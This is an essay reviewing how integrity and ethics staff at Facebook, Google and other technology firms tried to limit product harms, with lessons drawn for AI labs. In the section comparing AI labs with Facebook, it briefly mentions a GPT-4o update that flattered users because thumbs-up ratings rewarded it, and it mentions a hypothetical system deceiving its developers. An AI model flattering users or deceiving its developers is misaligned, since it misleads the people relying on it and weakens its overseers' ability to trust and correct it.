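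Kaplan and other executives objected. According to people who heard him, Kaplan asked what would happen to a troop of Girl Scouts who shared many posts to sell cookies. He later said he did not remember the example but had been concerned about publishers with enthusiastic followers. Zuckerberg heard both sides in a short meeting and told the team to go ahead but cut the weighting by 80%. People briefed on the meeting said he also asked the team not to bring him something like that again. Uribe left within the year.

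Other projects survived in weaker forms, including penalties for publishers that repeatedly shared false news. The policy team's objections ended work on a system for identifying extremely polarised content. Chris Cox, the chief product officer and the teams' main supporter among the executives, left in 2019 after losing most of his fights over their proposals. A researcher who later resigned wrote in a parting note that fear of how outsiders would react had "prematurely stifled or severely constrained" well-supported improvements (quoted in *Joel Kaplan's Policy Team Sways Big Facebook Decisions Like Alex Jones Ban*).

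### The 2018 ranking change

Rachel Metz of CNN reported in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that in late 2017 people were commenting on, liking and resharing Facebook posts less than before. In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would promote "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, by showing people more from their friends and family and less professionally made video, which research had linked to lower well-being. He presented the change as a sacrifice because he expected people to spend less time on the site.

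Internal memos and training videos show that Facebook also wanted to stop the decline in engagement. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the point system Facebook used to measure success. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a significant comment or reshare was worth 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

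Before those multipliers were applied, a holiday photograph with 100 likes would earn 100 points, while a post with ten likes and 20 long, angry comments would earn 610. Angry comments, which are easy to provoke, scored as much as friendly ones.

The change did roughly what the business needed. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, but the fall in comments had slowed and the number of people using the site each day had mostly improved. Users also found posts from people close to them more meaningful. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

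Complaints from outside the company were more specific. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that the new ranking had led a Polish political party to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, by the party's own estimate. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

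Publishers and political parties had an interest in blaming Facebook, and BuzzFeed had just lost 13% of its traffic, so the researchers' own measurements are better evidence. The researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the new formula rewarded heavily.

The same month, a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", meaning posts that reach somebody who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original author. Staff later focused on a narrower part of the formula called downstream MSI. When Facebook decided whether to show someone a post, it estimated how many comments and shares the post would attract as it spread to that person's friends and then to their friends, and it boosted posts that were likely to spread. Staff wanted to remove this boost, which would not have deleted any posts or stopped anyone from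 sharing them.

Early tests on posts about civic affairs and health reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in the spring of 2020. In April Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, asked Zuckerberg to extend it. She told colleagues afterwards that he didn't think they "could go broad". He was open to testing the idea, but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

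Zuckerberg had therefore let staff fix the ranking for two sensitive subjects, civic issues and health, but would extend the fix to others only if it reduced engagement little or not at all. Even this limited fix may have missed most of the posts it was meant for. At a Senate hearing, transcribed in Rev's *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Testifies on Children & Social Media Use* (2021), Haugen said Facebook's software was so bad at recognising civic and health posts that it left 80% to 90% of them under the old formula.

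Haugen also testified that Zuckerberg had refused to remove the boost even in countries at risk of violence, if doing so reduced MSI at all. Hagey and Horwitz give a slightly more favorable account, reporting that Facebook was already making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. To explain his refusal, Haugen offered only a theory that she and Horwitz had formed while reading the notes together, that employees' bonuses depended on MSI. But Zuckerberg had reason enough to refuse without the bonuses, because staff were asking him to weaken a measure he had adopted for fear that people would drift away from Facebook.

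In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. This was close to what Stepanov had requested sixteen months earlier. In the meantime, a mob had attacked the US Capitol, critics had blamed Facebook for helping the attack's organisers, and user surveys had shown that people wanted less politics.

The integrity staff probably deserve credit for the civic and health fix. They found the problem, designed the remedy and tested it, and the published documents do not show anyone else at the company pressing for it. The later expansion is harder to attribute to them, because Facebook had several other reasons for it by then.

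### What the staff won

The staff's clearest victory concerned the "angry" emoji. From 2017 Facebook counted each emoji reaction as five likes, and an employee soon warned that this could favour controversial posts and spam. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic content. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) describes what happened next.

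Facebook had already cut the value of every reaction to four likes in 2018. In July 2019 employees proposed cutting several of them to one like or zero, but somebody stopped the worldwide change at the last minute. One employee wrote that the company had chosen caution because it did not want to treat emotions differently. Staff tried again later that year and failed. In 2020, after further research showed that people disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, Facebook cut every reaction to one and a half likes. That September it cut the angry reaction to zero.

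Users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. Their unchanged activity is less surprising given that people clicked "angry" about 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times. Even at five points each, the angry clicks would have produced only about 2 billion points, compared with 63 billion from likes.

The episode is encouraging in one way, since employees with good data eventually persuaded Facebook to change a formula that affected billions of people. But it took them more than a year, even though the change turned out not to reduce how much people used Facebook. If the angry reaction had been more popular, the company might still not have made the change.

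Approved measures did not always work, either. Facebook could halve the score of a post it considered harmful, which was enough to push an ordinary post, with a score of a few hundred, far down the feed. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion, so high that those posts stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved.

The staff won more around the 2020 election, but the gains didn't last as long. Zuckerberg made the election a priority and met regularly with a team of more than 300 people from across the company, according to Editor & Publisher's *As midterms loom, elections are no longer top priority for Meta CEO*. Before the vote, Facebook adopted temporary settings that slowed the spread of posts. It turned many of them off afterwards and had to restore some on 6 January 2021, when rioters stormed the Capitol.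 One of these "Break the Glass" measures capped the weight of live videos at 60, down from as high as 600.

Haugen testified that Facebook said the settings had raised concerns about free speech, but reversed them because it wanted growth back. Facebook's critics can't show that leaving the settings on would have prevented the riot. The reversal does show that integrity staff had effective tools ready but could use them only while the chief executive thought the danger was exceptional.

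### The end of the Civic Integrity team

In December 2020, a month after the US election, Facebook broke up Civic Integrity, its unit of roughly 300 people working on elections and political harm. The Information's *Facebook Splits Up Unit At Center of Contested Election Decisions* reported that its members would join a larger organisation called Central Integrity under Guy Rosen. Samidh Chakrabarti, who led the unit, was on leave and expected to look for a new role.

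Time reported that Rosen denied Facebook had disbanded the team. A reorganisation can be an honest attempt to apply good work more widely, but a former member told the magazine that the remaining teams had less power. Haugen said that most of the seven people in her next group had come from Civic Integrity, and that within six months of the reorganisation all seven had either moved elsewhere in Facebook or left the company. She said she realised that the problems needed outside help when Civic Integrity was broken up.

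Later events support her reading more than Rosen's. By the 2022 midterm elections, about 60 people at the company, by then called Meta, worked mainly on elections. *Facebook Election Backsliding*, by the campaign group Accountable Tech, quotes Chakrabarti's complaint that Meta's plans for those elections did not mention temporary ranking changes. That September, Meta also cut its Responsible Innovation team, whose job was to consider the downsides of new products. Taylor's *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (2022) notes that a vice president had praised the team a year earlier.

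### Meta's defence and the outside studies

Facebook executives said the leak gave a false impression. Nick Clegg, then vice president of global affairs, accused The Wall Street Journal of "deliberate mischaracterizations" in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021). Zuckerberg told investors that journalists were using selected documents "to paint a false picture of our company", as Vanian (2021) reported in *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg strikes back at media coverage and Apple*.

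Haugen chose which documents to copy, and Horwitz reported much of the story both before and after he met her. Gizmodo also examined the documents and called them "unfiltered, if fragmented". Employees who want a change have reason to write alarming memos, and executives often answer in conversation. Facebook could have corrected any distortion by publishing the rest of its research, but it released only a little of it.

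Rosen had made a better argument in 2020. He pointed out that an account of the proposals Facebook refused left out dozens that it had adopted. Among other things, Facebook had stopped recommending groups that repeatedly broke its rules, hired outside fact-checkers and built up a safety and security workforce of more than 35,000. Most AI safety staff would welcome a fraction of those resources. But a company can spend heavily on removing bad posts while its ranking formula keeps promoting more of them, and the integrity staff had struggled to change that formula.

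In *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*, Zuckerberg also cited the MSI change to employees as proof that Facebook did not put profit first, since the company had made it knowing people would spend less time on the site. Pixel Envy's *Zuckerberg Zags* called this a strange example because the leaked documents described the harm the change had done. Facebook did accept that people would spend less time on the site, but it hoped to save the comments and daily visits that mattered more to its future.

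His other point was that political polarisation had grown in the United States while staying flat or falling in many countries where people used social media just as heavily. This is a good objection to blaming Facebook for polarisation in general, but a weaker one to the claim that Facebook was making matters worse in particular places. Evidence against Facebook from Spain is also limited. Constella Intelligence, a security company, found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence in 2017, but the clashes themselves may explain much of the rise.

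The best outside tests came from a partnership between academics and Meta. In 2023 Andrew Guess of Princeton and his colleagues published two experiments in *Science*, which covered three months around the 2020 election. In one, they gave some Facebook users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. These users spent less time on the site and saw less uncivil content, but more political posts and more material from untrustworthy sources. In the other, the researchers removed reshared posts. People then saw less news from untrustworthy sources, but also knew less about current events. Neither change detectably affected how polarised people were.

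The second experiment supports what integrity staff had reported about the content of reshares. Together, the two experiments count against the stronger claim that the ranking was making individual users more hostile, at least over a few months. But they did not test the 2018 change, and they could not have detected its effect on parties and publishers, because changing the feeds of a few thousand Americans would not have stopped the Polish party from posting its attacks.

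In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and his colleagues pointed out another problem, also in *Science*. Facebook had been using its emergency election measures during part of the first experiment, so the ordinary feed contained less misinformation than usual. Readers of the study could wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal ranking protected people from misinformation. The criticism does not overturn the findings about polarisation. The drop in misinformation is also some of the best independent evidence that the emergency measures worked.

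### How closely AI labs resemble Facebook

AI labs also have growth targets, and their safety staff usually measure harms but can't stop a launch. The closest parallel is the GPT-4o update that flattered its users. In that case thumbs-up ratings, like MSI, looked like a reasonable measure of what people liked but rewarded something harmful. But OpenAI withdrew the update within days, much faster than Facebook dealt with the angry emoji.

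Facebook's staff had far better evidence than most AI safety researchers do. They could change a setting for some users and soon measure how much less misinformation those users saw. A researcher who fears that a future system might deceive its developers cannot run that comparison. If Facebook's staff could show the harm and were still overruled when a remedy threatened engagement, AI researchers with more speculative warnings should not expect evidence alone to persuade their managers.

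A lab may find it easier to be cautious before it has a product. Facebook had nearly three billion users, and its managers could see immediately what they lost by adopting a safety measure. OpenAI gave up almost no revenue when it held back GPT-2. This advantage shrinks once a lab has hundreds of millions of users and can measure how often they return, as the leading chatbot companies now can.

AI labs also depend more on people they can't easily replace. Facebook broke up a team of 300 without any obvious damage to its business, and its integrity staff seem to have left one at a time. Losing its best researchers would hurt an AI lab more. But safety staff who don't help build its models may have little more leverage than Haugen's colleagues had.

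### What disclosure achieved

Haugen's disclosures got a quick result on a subject she had never worked on, while integrity staff had needed more than a year to reduce the value of one emoji. She copied Facebook's research on how Instagram affected teenagers, which any employee could read. In late September 2021, as anger over that research grew, Facebook suspended work on a version of Instagram for children aged 10 to 12, KQED reported.

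Senators could also use the documents to challenge the company's witnesses. A Facebook executive had played down the research at a hearing the week before Haugen testified, and she could answer with the company's own figures. Several senators used her appearance to promote bills on children's privacy and on ranking algorithms, but none of those bills had become law three years later. Haugen had wanted a specialist regulator with access to Facebook's data, and Congress did not create one.

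State attorneys general opened a joint investigation into Instagram's effects on children a few weeks after Haugen testified, and dozens of states sued Meta in 2023. In March 2026 a jury in New Mexico, which had brought its own case, found that Meta had misled the public about children's safety and imposed penalties of $375 million. New Mexico had also investigated Meta with undercover accounts, so the verdict did not result only from Haugen's leak. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents and its executives to testify under oath, which no integrity team could do.

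These cases were about children, and disclosure achieved much less on political content, where the integrity teams had fought hardest. In January 2025 Kaplan, whom Zuckerberg had just promoted to lead global affairs, announced that Meta was ending its American fact-checking programme, which Rosen had listed among the company's achievements, and would show people more political content again.

The leak may also have made work harder for the people who stayed and left them with less evidence to disclose. Facebook soon restricted access to some internal discussions about safety. In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on harm to children in virtual reality. Documents they and others gave to Congress suggested that lawyers had begun to screen sensitive studies more closely after Haugen's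 disclosures. Meta called the claims nonsense and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since 2022.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, who had advised Zuckerberg on dealing with governments, published a memoir in 2025. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking, she alleges that he and other executives deceived the public and lied to Congress. Meta disputed the book and used a non-disparagement clause, much like those in OpenAI's exit agreements, to persuade an arbitrator to stop her from promoting it. Her account is harder to check than Haugen's because it relies heavily on her memory of private conversations.

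The practical lesson for an employee of an AI lab is to have records. With hers, Haugen could show that Facebook had measured a harm, tested a remedy and declined to use it more widely. Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, which it reportedly began without the safety board's approval, might have made a similar story in 2022, but nobody leaked the documents. When the test became public in 2024, Microsoft at first denied that it had used GPT-4, then confirmed it.

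## What studies of ethics and compliance staff find

Leaks as large as Haugen's are rare, so research on how ethics staff fare at other technology companies has relied mostly on interviews. Four studies published between 2019 and 2023 draw on 89 interviews, a survey and some fieldwork. Participants gave similar accounts of colleagues who were usually friendly and agreed that ethics mattered, but often had no time or money to act on ethics advice. Older research on discrimination and privacy law helps explain this, and suggests why some compliance staff may have done better.

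### Ethics as somebody's job

*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) uses the term "ethics owners" for employees responsible for getting ethics work done across their company. The term comes from Silicon Valley, where the employee responsible for a project is said to "own" it. The researchers attended ethics owners' meetings and interviewed 17 people from companies with more than 1,000 employees. Most of the interviewees were team leaders with technical backgrounds. One woman had turned the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a guide for screening out customers. Nearly everyone said outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed.

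Metcalf and colleagues described three beliefs, or "logics", that limited what ethics owners could do. One was meritocracy, the belief that people succeed in technology because they are the most able. Companies that believe this tend to trust their engineers to judge social harms as well as code, and to dismiss lawmakers who get technical details wrong. An engineer can also reject a warning as technically unrealistic, even when the harm depends on how people behave.

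Another was technological solutionism, the belief that technology can fix social problems. It led companies to turn ethics into checklists and software toolkits. These are useful, but a team that completes a checklist can think it has settled a question it has barely discussed. The remaining belief was market fundamentalism, which holds that the market will reward the best products. It left ethics owners looking for measures that cost the company nothing. One research leader said people would ignore an ethics procedure that held them up without adding value, "because they don't have to".

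Ethics owners also used these beliefs to their advantage. Many told engineers that ethical products were better products, which made the work easier to accept. But that argument does not help when a harmful product works well and sells.

*Ethics Owners* (Moss and Metcalf, 2020), a longer report based on interviews and observation, adds that technology companies are good at solutions that work everywhere, while harms depend on the setting. A company can run one fairness test on every product, but somebody still has to find out how a particular hospital or police force will use the results. A forum summary lists the report's six main tensions, which include effects that nobody can measure and the interests of people who don't use the product. These two are related because a company collects far more data about its users than about anyone else.

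### Launches, targets and reorganisations

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in the United States. More than half worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Most said their companies acted only when the press or a regulator pushed them. Some had learned to ask in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. In several cases, the company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to be deployed.

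Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, looked more closely at why sympathetic colleagues did so little. They conducted 25 interviews, 21 of them with people who had worked on or studied responsible AI. Product managers controlled the time and money needed for a new dataset or a fairness test, and they had to meet a launch date set by senior leaders. They often consulted ethics staff only after engineers had trained the model. An ethics adviser could have suggested a different design early in the project, but by this stage almost anything she proposed would delay the launch.

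Some managers never consulted ethics staff. A director at one large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed its fairness team, because the company was well managed and such problems rarely surfaced. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at big technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny and made up of acquaintances, but it suggests that a team well known at conferences can be almost unknown within its own company.

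Company targets made the work harder. A doctoral student whom Ali and colleagues call James had interned at a company that depended on engagement. His group had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it, and he never saw evidence strong enough. Nobody had to prove that the feature was safe, so the default was to leave it alone whenever the evidence was uncertain. Facebook's integrity staff faced a similar demand for proof when they tried to change how the site ranked posts.

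James had three bosses in three months. Software companies often reorganise, and this is particularly bad for ethics staff, who often have little formal authority and depend on engineers they have got to know. A reorganisation that moves ethics staff into product teams can involve them earlier, but it can also put them under the managers whose launches they may need to delay.

### What happens to employees who object

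Ordinary engineers often notice problems before any ethics specialist does. In the summer of 2022, Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers, mostly in North America and Europe, about ethical concerns they had had at work, and interviewed 21 of them (*It's about power*, 2023). The most common concerns were military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance. The researchers recruited people who had such concerns, so their figures cannot show how common these concerns are among engineers in general.

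The most useful finding is that an objection's success depended heavily on how much of the business it called into question. One engineer reported a possible fault in software that simulated lifting cranes. His company was anxious to get the simulations right after several serious accidents, so it investigated and found a data-entry error. Another engineer worked for a payday lender and thought the whole business was wrong. He never saw a way to raise this, because it would have meant asking the founders to close their company.

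The same difference probably applies to AI safety. A researcher who wants a model to refuse more questions about poisons is asking for a better product. If she wants the lab to stop building more capable models, she is challenging the reason it exists, and the engineers' experience suggests she will have much less success.

Some engineers got what they wanted by giving reasons other than their ethical concerns. A machine-learning researcher worried that his project, which identified people from photographs, would lead to surveillance. He persuaded his managers to build a tool that only checked whether two pictures showed the same person, partly by arguing that the team was too small for the original plan. That argument would no longer hold if the company hired more people.

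Others refused outright. An engineer working on hospital software would not rush out an update that might endanger patients, and told his manager to discipline or fire him. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. In another case, a client wanted software that rounded off the locations of houses, which could wrongly deny people flood insurance. The engineer suggested marking borderline cases for a further check. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. Resignations stopped a few small projects that had no other competent developer, but in other cases the company hired a replacement.

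Money and immigration status affected who could take such risks. One engineer found it easier to leave because he had received life insurance money after his father died. Another said that Indian engineers on American work visas who lose their jobs often have to take whatever work they can find. A company that relies on its employees to raise problems will hear most from those who can afford to lose their jobs.

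Ethics staff ran similar risks even though raising problems was their job. A man whom Ali and colleagues call Dave had started the AI ethics work at his company. He left because he expected to discover a serious problem near a launch and have to become a whistleblower without any protection. Staff from marginalised backgrounds often felt a stronger duty to speak up, and many participants cited Gebru's departure from Google as evidence of the risks of doing so.

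### Compliance that changes little

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman had studied a similar problem in employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not spell out how employers should comply. Companies responded by opening equal opportunity offices, writing policies and setting up grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these measures to other companies as the proper way to obey the law. Judges gradually came to treat them as evidence that an employer was fair, sometimes without asking whether the measures worked.

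Edelman called this symbolic compliance. A company could satisfy a court by having the right office, even if it hired and promoted much the same people as before. She thought committed staff could use such an office to change a company, but that outsiders could not tell from its existence whether it had changed anything, and that the law gave companies little reason to find out.

Ali and colleagues used a related idea that organisational researchers call decoupling. It occurs when staff ignore a company's policy, or follow it carefully without achieving its intended result. For instance, a team could run a fairness test on every model and never change one because of the results. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey of people who audit algorithms, in which 80% said they had made recommendations that their clients or employers did not implement. An auditor would count among the 80% after a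 single such recommendation, so the figure doesn't show how often recommendations were ignored.

Procedures can also make people comfortable with danger. Metcalf and colleagues compared technology companies with NASA before the Challenger disaster of 1986, drawing on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account. NASA's engineers and managers had followed their risk procedures conscientiously, but at each step they tolerated a little more evidence that something was wrong. NASA at least knew which outcomes were unacceptable, such as the death of a crew. Metcalf and colleagues thought technology companies had no comparable limit, so reviewers might approve one slightly worse product after another.

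### The dispute over privacy officers

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, reached a more hopeful conclusion about privacy. They interviewed chief privacy officers, mostly at large companies, and published their fullest account in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). Especially in the United States and Germany, they found officers with real authority, trained staff in the business units and influence over company strategy.

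They thought vague law had helped. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish unfair or deceptive treatment of customers without first listing every forbidden practice, and state laws required companies to disclose data breaches. Executives therefore needed someone who could predict what regulators and the public would accept. As Rakova and colleagues summarise the argument, this uncertainty made companies rely on their privacy professionals' judgement, which gave those professionals power.

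Edelman had found that vague law let companies choose an easy way to comply. Both findings can be true if the effect of vague law depends on what happens after a failure. A person who doesn't get a job may never learn that the employer discriminated against her, but a company that loses its customers' data has to tell them. The privacy officers also faced a regulator that could change its demands, so last year's policy might not protect the company this year.

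Ari Waldman, another American law professor, interviewed engineers, lawyers and privacy specialists. He argued in *Industry Unbound* (2021) and earlier articles that the privacy officers' ambitious ideas rarely reached the people designing products. Engineers often thought privacy meant security or getting users to accept a notice. Companies produced assessments, training and audits that looked like compliance while they continued to collect data. He thought privacy law was following the pattern Edelman had described.

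Part of the disagreement comes from who answered the questions. Bamberger and Mulligan sought out respected privacy chiefs, who had reason to believe they were influential. An engineer might never hear about a product that a privacy chief had persuaded executives to drop. Both accounts could be right if privacy officers influenced the large decisions that reached them but had much less effect on everyday design.

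### Project Dragonfly

Google gave its privacy staff a formal role in product launches. In 2011 the company settled FTC charges that it had misled users of its social network Buzz about their privacy. The settlement required a company-wide privacy programme and outside audits for 20 years. By 2017 every new product had to go through legal, privacy and security reviews, whereas most of Google's later ethics reviews were reportedly voluntary.

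Dragonfly was a search engine Google was developing for China. It would have hidden results about subjects such as human rights and student protest, linked people's searches to their phone numbers and tracked their location. In January 2017 Google asked Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who had worked there for 14 years, to produce the privacy review. The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018) describes what happened next, based on accounts from Zunger and three anonymous employees.

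Zunger warned managers that the Chinese government could interrogate or detain people for their searches. Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's business in China, wanted the review to be a formality. Zunger recalled that when Beaumont heard the reviewers planned to check whether hackers could break in and whether users would control their own data, he replied, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions."

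The six to eight reviewers wrote their report anyway. They concluded that Google would have to operate as part of China's system of policing and surveillance, and that it would be difficult or impossible to resist government requests. Zunger planned to discuss this with Sundar Pichai and other senior leaders. Managers postponed the meeting several times, then held it in late June 2017 without telling him or the security team. Zunger left for a start-up and does not know what became of the report.

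Google did not answer The Intercept's questions. One executive, Caesar Sengupta, denied on Twitter that anyone had sidelined privacy and security staff. Gallagher (2018), in *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project*, notes that Sengupta did not mention his own leading role in Dragonfly. His denial carries less weight than a named reviewer's account that three colleagues supported, though all four had misgivings about how Google ran the project.

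Managers could get around the reviewers partly because so few people knew about Dragonfly. Google had told only a few hundred of its 88,000 employees, and had threatened to fire some of them if they discussed it with anyone else. The Intercept revealed the project in August 2018. Employees protested, 14 human rights groups condemned it, senators from both parties objected, and Vice President Mike Pence demanded that Google end it.

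Google's privacy team also learned from the reporting that Dragonfly's engineers had used data from 265.com, a Chinese web directory owned by Google. The site sent its visitors' searches on to Baidu, China's leading search engine. According to The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018), the engineers had collected those searches, looked at what Google would show for the same words, and used a tool to find which of the sites China blocked. They then built a list of thousands of sites for Dragonfly to hide.

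Google's procedures required privacy staff to review any such analysis of people's searches. The privacy staff confronted the executives in charge, and Google told the engineers to stop using the data. The engineers had to switch to Chinese-language searches by people in countries such as the United States and Malaysia. Those people search for different things, so the engineers could no longer make the results accurate for China. By December, Google had moved several groups of engineers to other work. Pichai told Congress that Google had no plans to launch the search engine "right now", and in July 2019 another Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had terminated it.

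Two unnamed employees said the loss of the data had effectively ended Dragonfly. That may overstate the privacy team's role, because other sources blamed the leaks and the public reaction, and the trade war between the United States and China had already slowed negotiations over Chinese approval. But the privacy staff seem to have made it much harder for Google to continue the project quietly. Unlike the protesters demanding its cancellation, they could name a specific rule that engineers had broken and a dataset they should lose.

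The reviewers raised serious objections in 2017 but could not stop the work. In 2018 they had much the same formal authority, but Google's executives had to answer to employees, reporters and Congress. The privacy team learned about the data only because of the leak, and its review rule then gave it stronger grounds to object.

### What gives ethics staff influence

Ethics staff most obviously lack a formal right to delay a launch. At a few companies in the study by Ali and colleagues, every new project began with an impact assessment, and a committee had to review and approve any sensitive use. Participants who described this process mostly liked it. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held at a machine-learning conference, several groups proposed a veto that nobody could overrule. This was a recommendation from people already interested in responsible AI, not evidence that vetoes work.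 Managers can also get around such a right by leaving the reviewers out, as happened with Dragonfly and as Microsoft reportedly did with the Deployment Safety Board. A reviewer is much harder to bypass if engineers cannot get the data or release the product without her approval.

Reviewers also seem to need a boss outside the product team. Product managers in these studies controlled the budgets that ethics staff depended on, and Beaumont treated reviewers as an obstacle to his project. Bamberger and Mulligan recommended putting privacy on the board's agenda. But Metcalf and colleagues found companies unsure whether ethics owners should report to a technical chief or to someone such as the chief lawyer. None of the four interview studies tested which arrangement worked better. A separate office may be more independent but hear about projects too late.

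There is broader agreement that outside law helps. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed expected the threat of fines to make executives take ethics more seriously, and legal standards to settle arguments with product teams. Some worried about crude rules, such as one requiring every platform to collect data on its users' race or sex. Edelman's work suggests another danger, that regulators will check whether a company has a safety office but not what the office has stopped.

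Employees also respond to what earns them a promotion. At nearly every meeting Metcalf and colleagues attended, ethics owners discussed how to include a measure of ethics in annual staff reviews. Early in his career, Dave had heard that everything would change if a chief executive made fairness one of the company's main targets. Choosing a numerical target is hard, however. Engineers who received fairness tools asked him and his colleagues at other companies for a pass mark, perhaps 80% or 85%, and often there was no good answer. Google's head of Responsible Innovation mentioned the same two figures when she discussed lowering the company's fairness standard.

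The evidence for these conditions comes mainly from employees' accounts of their own work. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, or the most restricted employees may have had worse experiences that they could not discuss. The researchers also did most of their interviews before ChatGPT came out, at companies quite unlike the new AI labs. OpenAI had only a few hundred employees in 2022, too few to fit Metcalf's and Ali's samples of large companies, and its safety staff included people who built its most important models.

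None of the four interview studies measured whether products became less harmful when ethics staff had more power. Measuring this would require records of what reviewers asked for, how often managers agreed, and what happened to users afterwards. AI labs could collect this information from their own release reviews, and an outside researcher could then compare launches where managers did what reviewers asked with launches where they did not.
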